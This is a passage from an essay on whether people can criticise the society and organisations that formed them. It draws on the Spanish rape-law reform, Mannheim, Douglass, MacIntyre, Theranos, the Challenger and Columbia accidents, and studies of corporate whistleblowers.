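In April 2018 a court in Navarre sentenced five men to nine years in prison for attacking an eighteen-year-old woman at a festival in Pamplona. Under Spanish law at the time, an attack counted as rape only if the attacker used violence or intimidation. The judges accepted that the men had left her unable to react, but they found neither violence nor intimidation, so they convicted the men of the lesser crime of sexual abuse. Huge crowds protested across the country, chanting that this was rape and not abuse.

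In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the men had used intimidation and were guilty of rape, and raised their sentences to fifteen years. In 2022 parliament abolished the separate crime of sexual abuse and made consent the test. The new law became known by a slogan from the protests, "only yes means yes".

Combining the two crimes required a new range of penalties, and some minimum sentences were lower than before. In Spain, people already serving a sentence benefit if a later law is milder. Courts therefore shortened more than a thousand sentences for sexual offences, including that of one of the five men. Parliament raised the penalties again in April 2023, but it couldn't apply the harsher rules to earlier crimes.

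Much of this supports Habermas. People without legal training used ordinary words to attack a distinction that the judges had to apply, and parliament replaced it. The Supreme Court's decision is weaker evidence, since it gave legal grounds and might have ruled the same way without the protests. But Luhmann's theory explains what happened next. The protesters could change the law only through a statute, and judges then applied that statute together with a rule about milder penalties that the protests had not addressed.

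### Blind spots that differ and blind spots that everyone shares

Luhmann's claim that every observer has a blind spot doesn't imply that there is something no observer can see, because one observer may see what another misses. Each of a person's eyes has a blind spot, for example, but the two fall in different parts of the view, so a person with both eyes open has no gap in their view.

In Spain, different people missed different things. After the verdict in 2018, the justice ministry asked an all-male committee of criminal lawyers to review the law on sexual offences, and added women only when critics objected. The ministers who later drafted the new law overlooked or dismissed its effect on existing sentences, although the judges' governing council had warned in 2021 that lower penalties would mean reviewing them. Somebody noticed each part of the problem, even though none of these people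 saw all of it. The warning about sentences failed because the government didn't act on it.

A blind spot that no two observers share is therefore a weaker obstacle than one that everybody shares. If only the officer has it, a colleague can point out what she has missed. If all her colleagues have it too, asking more of them won't help, and their agreement will probably make her more confident. (Checkers who learned their trade in the same place may well miss the same things.)

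An example from the law of rape also came close to the second kind. For centuries English judges held that a husband couldn't rape his wife, because by marrying him she had consented permanently. Most legislators, clergymen and newspaper editors saw nothing wrong with this. But in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill attacked a husband's power to force himself on his wife. The House of Lords rejected the rule in 1991.

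## Whether people can criticise the society that formed them

John Stuart Mill learned many of his ideas about justice from his father, James Mill, who had argued in 1820 that women did not need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. The younger Mill later attacked the power of husbands over wives, judging the society he grew up in by standards he had learned there.

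A sceptic might say that he can't have been as radical as he looks. The argument goes like this:

1. Critics get their standards from the society that formed them, through its language, schools, laws and religion.
2. Standards taken from a society can't condemn it. They can only condemn people who fail to live up to them.
3. A critic who uses her society's standards can therefore ask for repairs, but can't reject its basic arrangements.
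4. A critic who uses any other standards can't justify them to the people around her, so her choice of them is arbitrary.
5. Radical criticism of one's own society is therefore either impossible or arbitrary.

Unlike Luhmann's claim that every observer has a blind spot, this argument is about how critics judge what they do notice. A benefits officer might see exactly how her agency treats claimants and still be able to judge it only by the standards her society taught her.

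### Mannheim's paradox

The sociologist Karl Mannheim (1893–1947) published *Ideology and Utopia* in Germany in 1929. People had long accused their opponents of hiding selfish interests behind particular opinions. Marxists went further, saying that class shapes a person's whole way of thinking, but they didn't treat their own thinking as distorted. Mannheim applied the idea to everyone, including Marxists. According to Iris Mendel in *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia*, Mannheim exempted statements such as "twice two equals four", which give no clue to who first made them or where. But he thought any finding about society reflects the background of the person who made it.

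Mannheim's paradox is a problem for his thesis that all thinking about society depends on the thinker's position. If the thesis itself depends on Mannheim's position, people in other positions seem free to ignore it. If it holds regardless of position, then at least one claim about society doesn't depend on position, and the thesis is false.

Mannheim answered that a view can depend on a person's social position and still be right or wrong. He called this relationism. Suppose two people sketch a house from opposite sides. Each can draw the windows correctly or incorrectly, and someone who has both sketches knows more about the house than either person who drew them. Mannheim hoped that intellectuals could combine partial views of society in a similar way. He called them the "free-floating intelligentsia", a phrase he took from the sociologist Alfred Weber. He knew that individual intellectuals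 took sides, but they came from many classes, and he thought their education had taught them to see a problem from several points of view.

Few people have accepted Mannheim's view that intellectuals can think independently of their social situation. *Ideology, Epistemology and Work* records that Georg Lukács, a Marxist philosopher and former friend of Mannheim's, asked why only the intelligentsia's thinking should escape its situation. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, thought that intellectuals who believe themselves independent usually serve the ruling class. Many intellectuals of Mannheim's time did take sides by joining political parties, and some joined fascist movements. In 1933 the Nazis forced Mannheim out of his chair in Frankfurt, while Hans Freyer, who had set up the sociology department at Leipzig, supported Hitler. Morgan (2025), in *The intellectual odyssey of Karl Mannheim*,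 calls Mannheim's hopes for intellectuals elitist and naively optimistic.

Max Horkheimer, who later directed the Frankfurt School's institute, attacked Mannheim's thesis in *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930). He asked why an insight should depend on the thinker's situation any less than an error does. A tenant's position, for example, makes her more likely than her landlord to notice that the stairs are rotten, but her belief is still true. The thesis is therefore paradoxical only to someone who assumes that a belief with a social cause can't simply be true. Horkheimer also complained that if all thought is ideology, calling something ideology no longer criticises it. Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that sailors rebuild at sea, likewise denied that Mannheim or anyone else had a higher vantage point. He thought people could only narrow down the possible theories through research.

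The same reply works for standards. Mill could learn a principle from his father and then apply it to his father's opinions. But this shows only that a standard's origin doesn't discredit it. The sceptic can still say that the standards people learn from their society are too weak to justify condemning it.

### Frederick Douglass's Fourth of July speech

Immanent critique means judging a society or institution by norms already at work within it. Its defenders accept that critics learn their standards from their society, but argue that critics can still condemn it.

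In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, his Tanner Lectures of 1985, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer favours the "connected critic", who belongs to a society and argues with its other members from principles they share. He contrasts this with a common picture of the critic as something like an imperial judge in a colony, who applies advanced principles from outside and has no other interest in the place. A connected critic can find grounds for criticism in the society's own morality, because it includes ideals, founding texts and ceremonies as well as habits, and these often conflict. Walzer thinks moral progress comes less from new principles than from extending old ones to people they used to exclude.

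Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, used his country's own laws to criticise slavery in an Independence Day speech in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He praised the men who had signed the Declaration of Independence, then told his audience that the holiday was theirs, not his. He said he didn't need to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders had already admitted it in their laws. By his count, Virginia punished seventy-two crimes with death if a black man committed them, but only two of them if a white man did. Southern states also punished people for teaching slaves to read. Douglass said he would argue the point when someone showed him a law of that kind about animals.

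Meeting this request meant freeing more than three million people and abolishing the form of property on which the Southern economy depended. The sceptic could call that a repair, but it shows that applying an old principle to everyone can require radical change.

Chief Justice Roger Taney read the same principle differently, holding in the Dred Scott case of 1857 that the Declaration was not meant to include black people. Walzer accepts that nobody can settle such disagreements for good, but he thinks some readings are better than others because they make more sense of the text and fit better with the society's other values. Douglass's reading does well on that test, and even Taney conceded that the words seemed to cover the whole human family, but Taney's reading was the law.

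John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, avoided the contradiction more radically by telling the Senate in 1848 that there was "not a word of truth" in the claim that all men are born free and equal. A slaveholder who agreed with him wasn't a hypocrite. A critic who points out the contradiction can show people that they have to give up either slavery or the Declaration, but not which. Douglass could leave that choice to his listeners, many of whom already opposed slavery.

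### When a society's bad norms are consistent

In *Kritik von Lebensformen*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi wants immanent critique to do more than expose hypocrisy. Rachel Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, illustrates the difference with a society that believes talent, not birth, should decide how people fare. One critic says that birth still matters too much and that the society should live up to its ideal. Jaeggi's kind of critic argues that it can't, because successful parents will pass their advantages on to their children until birth matters more than talent again. On this view, the fault is in the ideal, and by understanding how it fails, the critic can work out a better one that nobody in the society held before. If this works, standards taken from a society can be used to transform it.

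Fraser doubts that it works. A person who adopts a goal and then makes it impossible to reach is being irrational, but she doesn't think a whole society has goals in that sense. A car has an engine that produces heat and a cooling system that removes it, and nobody thinks the car is faulty for that. The critic could reply that a self-defeating ideal is bad because it makes people suffer or disappoints them. But that reply relies on the judgement that suffering or disappointment is bad, which the critic would have to defend as any other moral critic would.

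Fraser's other objection concerns norms that are cruel but consistent. Suppose a community believes in punishing women who have sex before marriage, but it punishes only poor women and lets rich ones off. A critic who holds it to its own norm could demand that it punish the rich women too. Titus Stahl, who defends immanent critique, says that such a community has a reason to follow its norm, but a very weak one that moral reasons outweigh. Fraser replies that the moral reasons, not the norm, then settle what the community should do. She also denies that the community has even a weak reason to follow its norm. If she adopted, for no reason, a rule against wearing matching socks, and then found herself wearing a matching pair, she could drop the rule instead of changing her socks.

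Gilead, the theocracy in Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, is a harder test. Handmaids there must submit to sex with their masters, and they can't leave the role. Fraser points out that this doesn't make it wrong for a handmaid to resist. Even Gilead isn't fully consistent, since its commanders secretly run a brothel, but exposing them would at most get the brothel closed, without making the handmaids any freer.

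This is a serious objection to relying on immanent critique alone, but it doesn't prove the sceptic right. People learn more from a society than its official norms. A woman in Gilead might remember her mother comforting her when she was hurt, and judge the ceremony by what that taught her about cruelty. Walzer also allows for a minimal moral code alongside each society's own meanings. The woman would still have to explain why her standard is right, since people learn cruelty at home as well. A norm's presence in a society helps explain why people might listen to a critic who appeals to it, but it doesn't show that the critic is right. Fraser acknowledges that she offers no replacement for immanent critique.

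### Sociologists who study themselves

Pierre Bourdieu thought that people absorb their society's demands until these feel like common sense, so he had to explain how a sociologist could notice them. He answered that researchers should study their own position with the methods they use on everyone else, asking what their training leads them to overlook and what they stand to gain from a theory. In *Homo Academicus* (1984) he studied French professors, including himself, in this way and related their views of the 1968 student revolt to their standing in the university.

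These methods can reveal things that people miss about themselves. Bourdieu and his colleague Monique de Saint Martin examined the marks and written comments that a philosophy teacher in Paris gave each pupil. Among pupils with similar marks, those from less privileged families tended to get harsher comments. The teacher may have believed that the comments were about the work.

Luc Boltanski, who had worked with Bourdieu, objects in *On Critique* (2009) that this approach describes ordinary people as deceived about their own lives and the sociologist as the one who can tell them the truth. But people argue about fairness all the time, and they accuse each other of hidden interests much as Bourdieu did. Boltanski had studied letters that readers sent to *Le Monde* to denounce injustices, and found that people share a detailed sense of which complaints deserve a hearing. With the economist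 Laurent Thévenot, he showed that they draw on several standards of worth. If a manager promotes his nephew, one colleague may call it loyalty to family, and another may say that the job should have gone to the most efficient candidate. People routinely use one of their society's standards against another in this way, which the sceptic overlooks by writing as if a society had only one set of standards.

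Boltanski later acknowledged a weakness in his approach. A sociologist who only records people's complaints has little to say when they are resigned to something they ought to complain about. The pupils in Paris, for example, could hardly protest against a pattern that none of them could see from a single report. Bourdieu and Saint Martin saw it by comparing many reports, and a parents' association with the same records could have seen it too.

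### What outsiders within can see

Standpoint theorists go further than Boltanski and argue that people with little power can sometimes understand a society better than those who run it. Feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding developed the theory from the 1970s, adapting the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism better than their employers do.

In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins begins with Black women who worked as servants in white households. They cooked the meals, raised the children and saw how the family behaved in private. But they knew they would never belong to it, and they went home to communities that described white people quite differently. Collins calls this position the "outsider within". She thinks Black women in sociology are in a similar position, because their training taught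 them the discipline's theories about families and they can compare those theories with the families they grew up in.

If Collins is right, belonging to a system can help a person see it. The servant knows more than a stranger because she is inside the house, and she has less reason than the family to believe its flattering account of itself. Douglass had this advantage over his listeners in Rochester. As a child in Baltimore, he used to wake at night to the footsteps and cries of chained slaves whom traders were driving to the ships. Antislavery campaigning had made the traders cautious, he explained, so they moved the slaves in the dark, and respectable people could live in the same city and hear very little.

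Exclusion can also keep people ignorant. The servant might know about the family's quarrels but nothing about its investments. People in the same position often disagree, too, so critics ask whose standpoint counts. Many standpoint theorists answer that nobody gets a better view automatically, and that people have to develop one together, often through political struggle. The theory is most convincing about particular questions whose answers others can check. A benefits officer who once lived on housing support may know that the agency's letters regularly arrive after the reply deadline, and her colleagues can confirm this from the postmarks. Her past gives her no special knowledge of whether the agency can afford to raise its payments.

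Walzer adds that being on the margins of a society often gives people a motive to criticise it, but doesn't make them disinterested or objective. They may lose that motive once their own difficulties end. An officer who used to be a claimant could forget about the late letters after a few promotions.

### Does modern life make everyone reflective?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies force people to monitor themselves. Giddens pointed out that tradition no longer tells most people whom to marry or what work to do, and that experts keep supplying new information about both. Couples who marry today know that many marriages end in divorce, and this affects how they think about their own. Beck emphasised that industrial societies have to deal with dangers they created, such as pollution and nuclear accidents. He warned that a society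 can confront these side effects without anyone thinking clearly about them.

If everybody now has to reflect, societies should have no shortage of critics. Margaret Archer agreed that modern life demands more reflection than traditional life did, but she found that people do it in different ways and with different results. She distinguished four modes of inner conversation:

- communicative reflexives talk their thoughts over with people they trust before they act;
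- autonomous reflexives decide by themselves and then act;
- meta-reflexives examine their own thinking and doubt whether they can live by their ideals in society as it is;
- fractured reflexives become more distressed when they think about their problems, and don't arrive at a plan.

Archer interviewed twenty people for a book published in 2003. For *Making our Way through the World* (2007), she gave a questionnaire to 128 people in Coventry, an industrial city in England, and interviewed more than forty of them at length. Most people leaned towards one mode, and about a fifth were fractured. Communicative reflexives had mostly stayed close to the family and friends they grew up with, while autonomous reflexives had often moved away from them. Meta-reflexives tended to change jobs when an employer fell short of their ideals, so an organisation may lose the people most inclined to criticise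 it.

A sample of this size from one city can't show how common each mode is elsewhere. People may have become self-reliant because they moved away, or moved away because they were self-reliant, and it is hard to tell which from interviews about the past. Archer also relied on people's reports of their own thinking, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to doubt such reports.

Bouzanis (2021), in *On the assumption of self-reflective subjectivity*, also finds a gap in the theory. Archer describes people as putting a half-formed thought into words, listening to it and revising it, but doesn't explain where the thought comes from. Bouzanis asks whether it might come from a shared culture, which would bring back the sceptic's claim that critics get their standards from their society. He doesn't conclude that people can't reflect, because holding someone responsible or asking them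 to vote would make little sense if they couldn't.

### How a society can absorb its critics

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, thought that prosperous societies had become good at making criticism harmless. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that comfort and entertainment give people a stake in the system, and that even their complaints end up helping it run smoothly. One of his examples comes from research at the Hawthorne electrical works near Chicago. A worker said that the piece rates for his job were too low. An interviewer learned that he was worried about his wife's hospital bills, and the researchers concluded that these were the real reason for his complaint. Other workers might have shared his criticism of the rates, but once it was treated as one man's money trouble, the company could deal with it by helping him. A benefits agency does something similar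 if it quietly pays the one family that threatens to go to court but keeps the rule that led to the refusal.

Boltanski and Ève Chiapello found a larger example in France when they compared management handbooks from the 1960s and the 1990s for *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (1999). Protesters in 1968 had attacked bosses, hierarchy and dull work, and the later handbooks recommended teams, projects and personal initiative. Boltanski and Chiapello argue that employers adopted the demand for freedom in a form that also made jobs less secure. The change in language is striking, though handbooks are better evidence of what managers read than of what they did.

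In *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, Walzer says that Marcuse's picture of society looks wrong, or grossly exaggerated, to anyone who observes everyday life closely. He points to the American debates after the September 2001 attacks, in which writers challenged every national myth he could think of. Marcuse also had to explain how anyone could still see through such a society, and ended his book by placing some hope in its outcasts and outsiders.

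Criticism can partly succeed even when an organisation absorbs it, as when an employer gives workers the freedom they asked for and profits too. To find out whether an organisation has corrected a fault or only calmed the person who reported it, someone has to check whether the fault is still there. At Hawthorne, that meant checking the piece rates after the man's bills had been paid.

### How much distance a critic needs

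People often say that criticism requires critical distance, but Walzer remarks that it isn't clear how much. Too much can make a critic careless. In the 1960s Horkheimer complained that pedestrians had once crossed the street as they chose, looking out for horses, but now stood in groups of twenty or thirty, waiting for a light to change. He saw this as a sign that individuals were disappearing. Walzer replies that people at a crossing are often deep in conversation, perhaps about politics, and that their waiting may not matter at all. Horkheimer had an elaborate theory of mass society but hadn't looked closely at the pedestrians. Mendel cites Mannheim's warning of a similar danger for intellectuals, that books can give students the illusion of having shared other people's lives when they don't know those people's hardships.

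The critics who did see something important usually compared two things that most people around them kept apart. Douglass compared the Declaration with the slave laws, the servants Collins describes compared the family they worked for with their own, and Bourdieu and Saint Martin compared comments with marks. They all needed some distance from the particular practice they were judging, but none of them had to leave their society or do without its moral ideas.

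Critics may also need courage, which Walzer puts first among their virtues. In January 1977 a group of Czechoslovak citizens published Charter 77, which asked their communist government to respect two human rights treaties it had ratified and printed in its register of laws. Anyone who could read the register could have made the same criticism. Many signatories lost their jobs, and the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of the group's spokesmen, died that March after long police interrogations.

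The benefits officer risks much less, but she too depends on the organisation she would be criticising. She would probably learn more about its faults from a month at an advice centre for claimants than from a course in moral philosophy. She would also find it easier to report those faults if her supervisor had no say in whether she kept her job.

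## How roles and organisations weaken reflection

Unlike the people who signed Charter 77, many people who take part in something terrible at work never recognise anything to object to, because nothing in their job prompts them to ask what they are taking part in.

### The railway official who stopped asking

MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines J, a railway employee who schedules trains, monitors their drivers and deals with breakdowns. Early in his career J was mildly curious about what his trains carried, but his superiors firmly told him to take no interest, because it would distract him from his responsibilities. He got into the habit of not asking, and kept it when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews being taken to extermination camps. When questioned later, J said that he hadn't known and that "it was not for someone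 in my position to know". MacIntyre assumes that he was telling the truth.

Some roles do require people to ignore things, so J's defence isn't absurd. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if he is arrogant and winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office shouldn't return a handgun to a dangerously paranoid owner, whatever the rules say. People have to be able to tell such cases apart, and J couldn't do it by consulting the rules of his job, because those were the rules he needed to question. Before he failed to detect what was on the trains, he had already misjudged his role by accepting that his superiors' description of it settled what he ought to know.

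MacIntyre then asks whether J's society left him able to judge for himself. He argues that people can act as moral agents, who are rightly held responsible for what they do, only under three conditions:

1. They have an identity beyond their roles, and don't think that being good at a job is the same as being a good person.
2. They have grounds for confidence in their own judgement, because co-workers, family or friends have criticised it and it has stood up.
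3. They see themselves as accountable to other people as individuals, and not only as holders of a post.

Nobody can meet these conditions alone. MacIntyre thinks people need places where questioning the rules is part of everyday life, as it is in some families, workplaces, schools and churches. If he is right, the benefits officer's ability to step back from her agency depends partly on the people she regularly talks to.

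### Executives with more than one answer

In the 1970s MacIntyre took part in a study of decision-making in the American electric power industry, in which researchers put hypothetical scenarios to company executives (Beadle and Moore, 2006, *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation*). He noticed that the executives tended to answer much the same question differently depending on whether they were speaking as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and that they seemed quite unaware of it. They could consider a cut in total power consumption as a serious option when speaking as consumers or citizens, but not as executives.

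MacIntyre uses "compartmentalisation" to mean dividing life into roles with separate norms and no place from which to judge them together. All societies have different roles, but in a compartmentalised one an argument that counts at home may carry no weight at work. If a power company executive proposed at a policy meeting that customers should use less electricity, his colleagues might laugh, and if he persisted they would ignore him. The executives had all the information they needed. Their judgement failed first, because at the meeting they did not apply the standard they would have used as citizens.

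This is weak evidence for a claim about modern society. MacIntyre describes it as an incidental discovery and a mild example, and he gives no figures. It is also not always wrong to answer differently in different roles. A judge may have to sentence a man whom she would forgive as a neighbour, but she knows that her answer depends on her role.

It might seem to follow that compartmentalised people aren't to blame for what they fail to see. MacIntyre argues that they are, because they help to divide themselves:

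- Somebody has to manage the change from one role to the next, and people take pride in being adaptable.
- Every role leaves choices open. A ticket-seller, unlike a ticket machine, can be careful or careless. Anyone who asks how best to do a job will sometimes be led to ask whether to do it that way at all, and it takes self-discipline to stop short of that question.
- People whose attitudes in one role contradict their attitudes in another have to learn not to notice.

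He concludes that the divided self is the "co-author" of its own division. People may not know what their organisation is doing, but they are responsible for helping to keep themselves ignorant. He thinks the case against J is even stronger, because J could describe his way of life and was proud of it.

The last of these arguments is the weakest. People overlook influences on their choices without trying to, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when choosing stockings, so an executive who doesn't notice his inconsistency may not be refusing to see it. J is a clearer case because he was once curious and gave it up when told to. An officer who trained herself to stop wondering what became of the families she refused is in J's position, but one who never wondered may only be inexperienced.

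Open criticism can also become a role. MacIntyre remarks that some societies, including his own, have approved roles for people such as the "Indignant Protester", who follow routines that threaten nothing. Suppose the benefits agency appoints one officer to play devil's advocate at its monthly meeting. Her colleagues expect her to object, thank her when she does and move on to the next item. For MacIntyre, real conflict begins when people ask whether the established roles can be justified at all. But criticism can serve as a check without going that far. If the devil's advocate gets the database repaired, she has provided a check, even though her manager assigned her the role.

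### Employees who keep their own standards

MacIntyre may exaggerate how completely people adopt the values of the organisations they work for. Sinnicks (2012), in *A MacIntyrean Philosophy of Work*, defends much of MacIntyre's philosophy but thinks he overstates how far people accept modern society's dominant definitions of success. Many employees care little about their work and do it as a means to something else. They also create informal groups that quietly resist what managers want from them, even in hostile workplaces.

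Such employees have a standard that their employer didn't give them, which is part of what a check requires. But an officer who ridicules her targets in the canteen and still meets them every day has judged the agency without changing it. If she has stopped caring about the files, she will probably notice less in them.

*A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury* (Abadal and Potts, 2022) uses MacIntyre's ideas to describe Ian Gibbons, an employee who cared a great deal. He was a senior biochemist at Theranos, an American company that claimed it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors, kept departments apart so that employees wouldn't understand the whole project, and for many of them the first failure was in detecting that something was wrong.

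Gibbons knew that the technology didn't work and told colleagues so. Holmes tried to dismiss him, then kept him on with less information and no authority in the laboratory. He continued to argue by telephone for accurate tests. He was 67 and had cancer, needed the health insurance, and doubted that anyone else would employ him as a chemist. When lawyers called him to testify about the company's patents, he thought he would have to either lie or break a confidentiality agreement. He took his own life before the hearing.

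Abadal and Potts think that managers in a corrupt organisation leave conscientious employees to choose between assimilation and "silent protest", and that either choice does lasting moral harm. Their evidence is the case of one employee, Gibbons, which they take mainly from a journalist's book. A single case can't show how common such harm is, and because Gibbons was also ill and depressed, it can't show why he died.

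Gibbons's story complicates MacIntyre's view of roles. MacIntyre describes scientists who say nothing when their chief executive exaggerates their results, but who would never tolerate false data in a journal. They switch from one ethics of deception to another as they move between the two settings, often without noticing. Gibbons wouldn't switch. He held Theranos to the standards he had learned as a chemist, a role that Theranos didn't control. He could still detect and judge problems, but Holmes took away any chance of his judgment having an effect.

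### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealing the joints of a booster rocket had failed, letting hot gas burn through. The night before, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had argued against launching in such cold weather. A presidential commission criticised NASA's managers, and its report left the impression that they had knowingly taken a risk and broken their own rules to keep to the schedule.

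The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the Challenger launch as an example of misconduct but later rejected that explanation. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that in the thirteenth month of her research she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. For instance, a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. The commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching because its members thought this meant he had ignored it.

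Vaughan reconstructed nearly ten years of decisions from NASA's records. Together with details from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), her account runs as follows:

1. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the O-rings. When engineers first found a damaged one after a flight, they treated it as a sign of danger.
2. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and classed it as an acceptable risk.
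3. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. The damage they had accepted became a precedent.
4. When a later flight caused more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and the range of acceptable damage grew.
5. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three exceptionally cold nights, and hot gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed data on the effect of cold. But the second ring was undamaged and such weather seemed unlikely to return, so the work had low priority.
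6. A year later the forecast for Challenger's launch was as low as 18°F (about −8°C), as a Thiokol manager remembers in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. The engineers were worried, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually start to treat a departure from the standard as normal. It can happen without anyone making a decision that looks reckless at the time. Suppose a benefits agency investigates its error rate only if it is more than 25% higher than the year before. If the rate starts at 2% of files and rises by a fifth every year, it will pass 12% in ten years without an investigation. An officer who compared each year with the original 2% would raise the alarm in the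 second year.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw a similar mistake in NASA's reasoning. After one flight, an O-ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which rings failed in a test, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence of a design fault.

Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. NASA's budget and schedule had made it normal to live with flaws that didn't seem urgent. Information also shrank on its way up the hierarchy. Engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, but by the time the problem reached the top review it took up two pages and ten minutes.

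Roles also mattered on the last night. Thiokol's managers left the teleconference to talk among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, then supported it without any new data.

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told Vaughan that her account made the participants "sound like puppets". His own conduct supports him, since he opposed the launch while engineers with the same training and employer favoured it. But NASA's history after 1986 counts against blaming the accident on a few bad managers. Those responsible for the decision moved to other jobs or retired early, as Vaughan notes in *System Effects*, yet in 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up during re-entry because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch.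 Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and engineers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found the same pattern of accepted deviations there as in the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, as *NASA Revisited* explains, so this finding isn't independent support for her account. The board also insisted that individuals remain responsible for their actions, which is close to MacIntyre's view of J.

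NASA's engineers detected the problem fairly well, because they examined the O-rings after flights and recorded the damage. They first went wrong in judging it, when they stopped comparing the damage with the original design, a standard that didn't depend on how the shuttle performed, and relied on the shuttle's record of surviving instead. By the night before the launch, several of them had judged the danger correctly, but they couldn't stop the launch.

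### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

NASA had years of warnings, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the people who run some systems won't get a warning they can understand. The parts of these systems interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. Perrow thought that small failures in such a system would sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful everyone was. He called these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they result from how the system is built.

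His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument made it seem that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. They were watching closely but failed to detect the leak because of misleading readings.

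Perrow also doubted that an organisation could meet two conflicting needs in preventing such accidents. When parts interact unpredictably, the people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but when events move fast, everyone needs to follow central instructions immediately.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, thought some organisations managed to preserve reflection. In the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, orders normally come down through the ranks, but even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if something looks wrong. The crew train constantly, and their officers reward them for admitting mistakes. A sailor on the Carl Vinson once reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The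 crew sent the ship's aircraft to land bases until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a commendation in front of the crew. Vaughan (2024) treats air traffic control as the "negative case" in her own work, because it mostly gets things right.

Neither theory is easy to test. The Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether organisations that fail have the same habits. Perrow could explain any long run without an accident as luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour high reliability theory, but he found many near misses, some of them caused by safety measures.

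In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring fault, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signalled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. A man stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. But the driver in Wisconsin also shows how much can depend on someone who can stop things at the last moment, and the carriers are good at giving even junior sailors that power. Giving it to junior staff wouldn't have helped at Three Mile Island, where nobody understood the problem in time. It might have helped at NASA, because Challenger wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Engineers had worried for years about the part that failed.

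### What happens to insiders who speak up

Reporting a lost tool is part of a sailor's job, but an employee who reveals that her company is cheating is usually going against what her managers want. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

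| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Employees revealed about as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined, although looking for fraud is seldom part of an employee's job. Auditors also have their own reasons to keep quiet. The employees' true share may be higher, because some newspaper stories may have begun with a secret tip from an employee. Insiders can be good at detecting fraud because, as Dyck and colleagues explain, they come across evidence in their normal work, whereas outsiders have to search for it.

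Employees who reveal fraud often suffer for it. Of the 27 who did so, 37% hid their identity. Of the 17 or so who didn't, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". The group of 17 is small, but it includes only people who chose to come forward, and employees who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

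Money seems to make employees more willing to reveal fraud. Under an American law on fraud against the government, a person who brings forward relevant information can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Three employees in the study received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waits of five to ten years. Such claims are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in all other industries. Industries with more layers of management had fewer employee whistleblowers, but this didn't account for healthcare's higher share. Rewards didn't seem to encourage baseless accusations, since frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

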